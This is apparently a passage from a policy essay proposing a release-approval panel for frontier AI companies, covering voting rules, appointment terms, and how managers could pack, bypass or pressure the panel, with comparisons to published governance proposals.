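A company that discovers a flaw shouldn't have to wait two days for nine people to vote on the repair. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, considers a similar objection to internal audit teams, which check a company's controls and report to the board instead of to management. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors who found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

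Delay is easier to defend for a launch than for a repair, because a flaw stays in place until it is repaired. The company should therefore need the panel's approval only to add capabilities, widen access or loosen a safeguard. It should be free to withdraw a model, cut off users or tighten a filter without asking anyone.

Some repairs are harder to classify, because retraining a model to close one loophole can change how it behaves elsewhere. The company could install such a repair immediately and withdraw the new version if the specialists don't sign within three days. Managers might be tempted to call an upgrade a repair, so somebody outside the product team should check a sample of the changes labelled as repairs.

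For ordinary launches, a 48-hour wait is short. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and 48 hours is less than 2% of that interval.

### How the rule can go wrong

Managers who choose five of the nine members can expect to win most votes. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, also has nine appointed members. France's president and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint three each to single nine-year terms, and a third of the seats change every three years. A company could let the chief executive, the board and an outside body appoint three members each to single three-year terms, with three seats changing every year. No appointer could then choose a majority alone, and even someone who controlled all three appointers would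 need two yearly rounds of appointments to fill five seats.

Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers would suit the outside body's three members. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on such companies for its income. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) says that nobody should be able to remove members for what they decide. Warning signs of packing would include resignations soon after a no vote, and new members who vote yes far more often than the people they replaced.

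A company can also bypass its panel. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Under the worked rule, the only protection against this is publicity. The sign of a bypass would be that panel members first hear about a release in the news.

Planned absences are easier to spot because the default changes at release. A member who wants to please management without openly defending a model will therefore attend approval votes but miss motions to end deployments. Someone should compare each member's attendance at the two kinds of vote and read the written reasons too.

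Suspensions could become routine. A high share of lapsed suspensions wouldn't prove that they had, since a threshold of three votes is bound to produce false alarms. It would be more worrying if suspensions kept lapsing without a new test, a repair or any votes from the missing members. A panel that never suspended anything despite several serious incidents would probably be failing too.

Deadline pressure may be the hardest problem to fix. The 48-hour wait removes the advantage of sending results late, but managers can still promise customers a launch date before the panel votes. Schuett notes that staff have strong incentives to judge safeguards adequate when the alternative is an expensive pause, and that they may just tick boxes. One sign of this pressure would be a member who first writes "not enough evidence" and then votes yes although nobody has run the test. Another would be a higher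 share of yes votes for models whose launch date the company has already announced.

Internal auditors would be well placed to look for these patterns. They could also collect the ballots, so that managers would see the totals but not who voted no. Gomez and colleagues list release gates and override controls among the things auditors could examine, and consider this kind of audit cheaper and less disruptive than auditing the models themselves. A deployment without the required sign-offs could trigger an unscheduled review. The review takes six to eight weeks, so it would expose a bad habit more often than it would stop a particular launch.

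Auditors who check only the voting can miss a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but did not patch known software flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017. Auditors can also come under management's influence, as Schuett warns, so outside reviewers are still needed. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

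### What others have proposed

In the closest published proposal, Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have a permanent committee to review model releases. They set out options for majorities, quorums, abstentions and emergency meetings. They don't recommend a single combination, but they warn that too high a majority or quorum could "bias the board towards inaction". Under the worked rule, that bias is mainly a problem after release, when inaction leaves a model running, so the rule lets three members suspend a deployment.

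In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. It decides by a majority of members present. Its remote meetings need at least two days' notice except in an emergency, a rule almost the same as clause 6. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a company's directors could be allowed to override an ethics board if they reach the same majority. Directors who set up a release panel would probably want this power, and if they have it, the company should publish every use of it.

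*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes two bodies for decisions about using advanced models inside a company. A team of employees would test the model and write a report, and an independent board would make the final decision, consulting outside experts if uncertain. The worked rule also separates testing from deciding. The paper prefers outsiders for the board because employees have more conflicts of interest, and it warns that such a board may achieve little if others can disband or overrule it. A company could also apply clauses 1 and 2 to a model's first wide internal use.

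Williams and Freund suggest that directors should approve any model above a certain capability level. This would be much simpler to adopt, since the board already exists, and managers can't abolish it. But directors meet too rarely to deal with an attack on a Saturday night. A company could reasonably have directors vote on whether to approve its most capable models and leave suspensions to a panel that is always on call.

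Most companies would be starting with little published risk governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 49%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to release a model. A company may do more in private than its policy promises, so these scores could be too low.

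Only G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee at management level. It consists of four senior staff, including the company's top lawyer, so it can split two against two.
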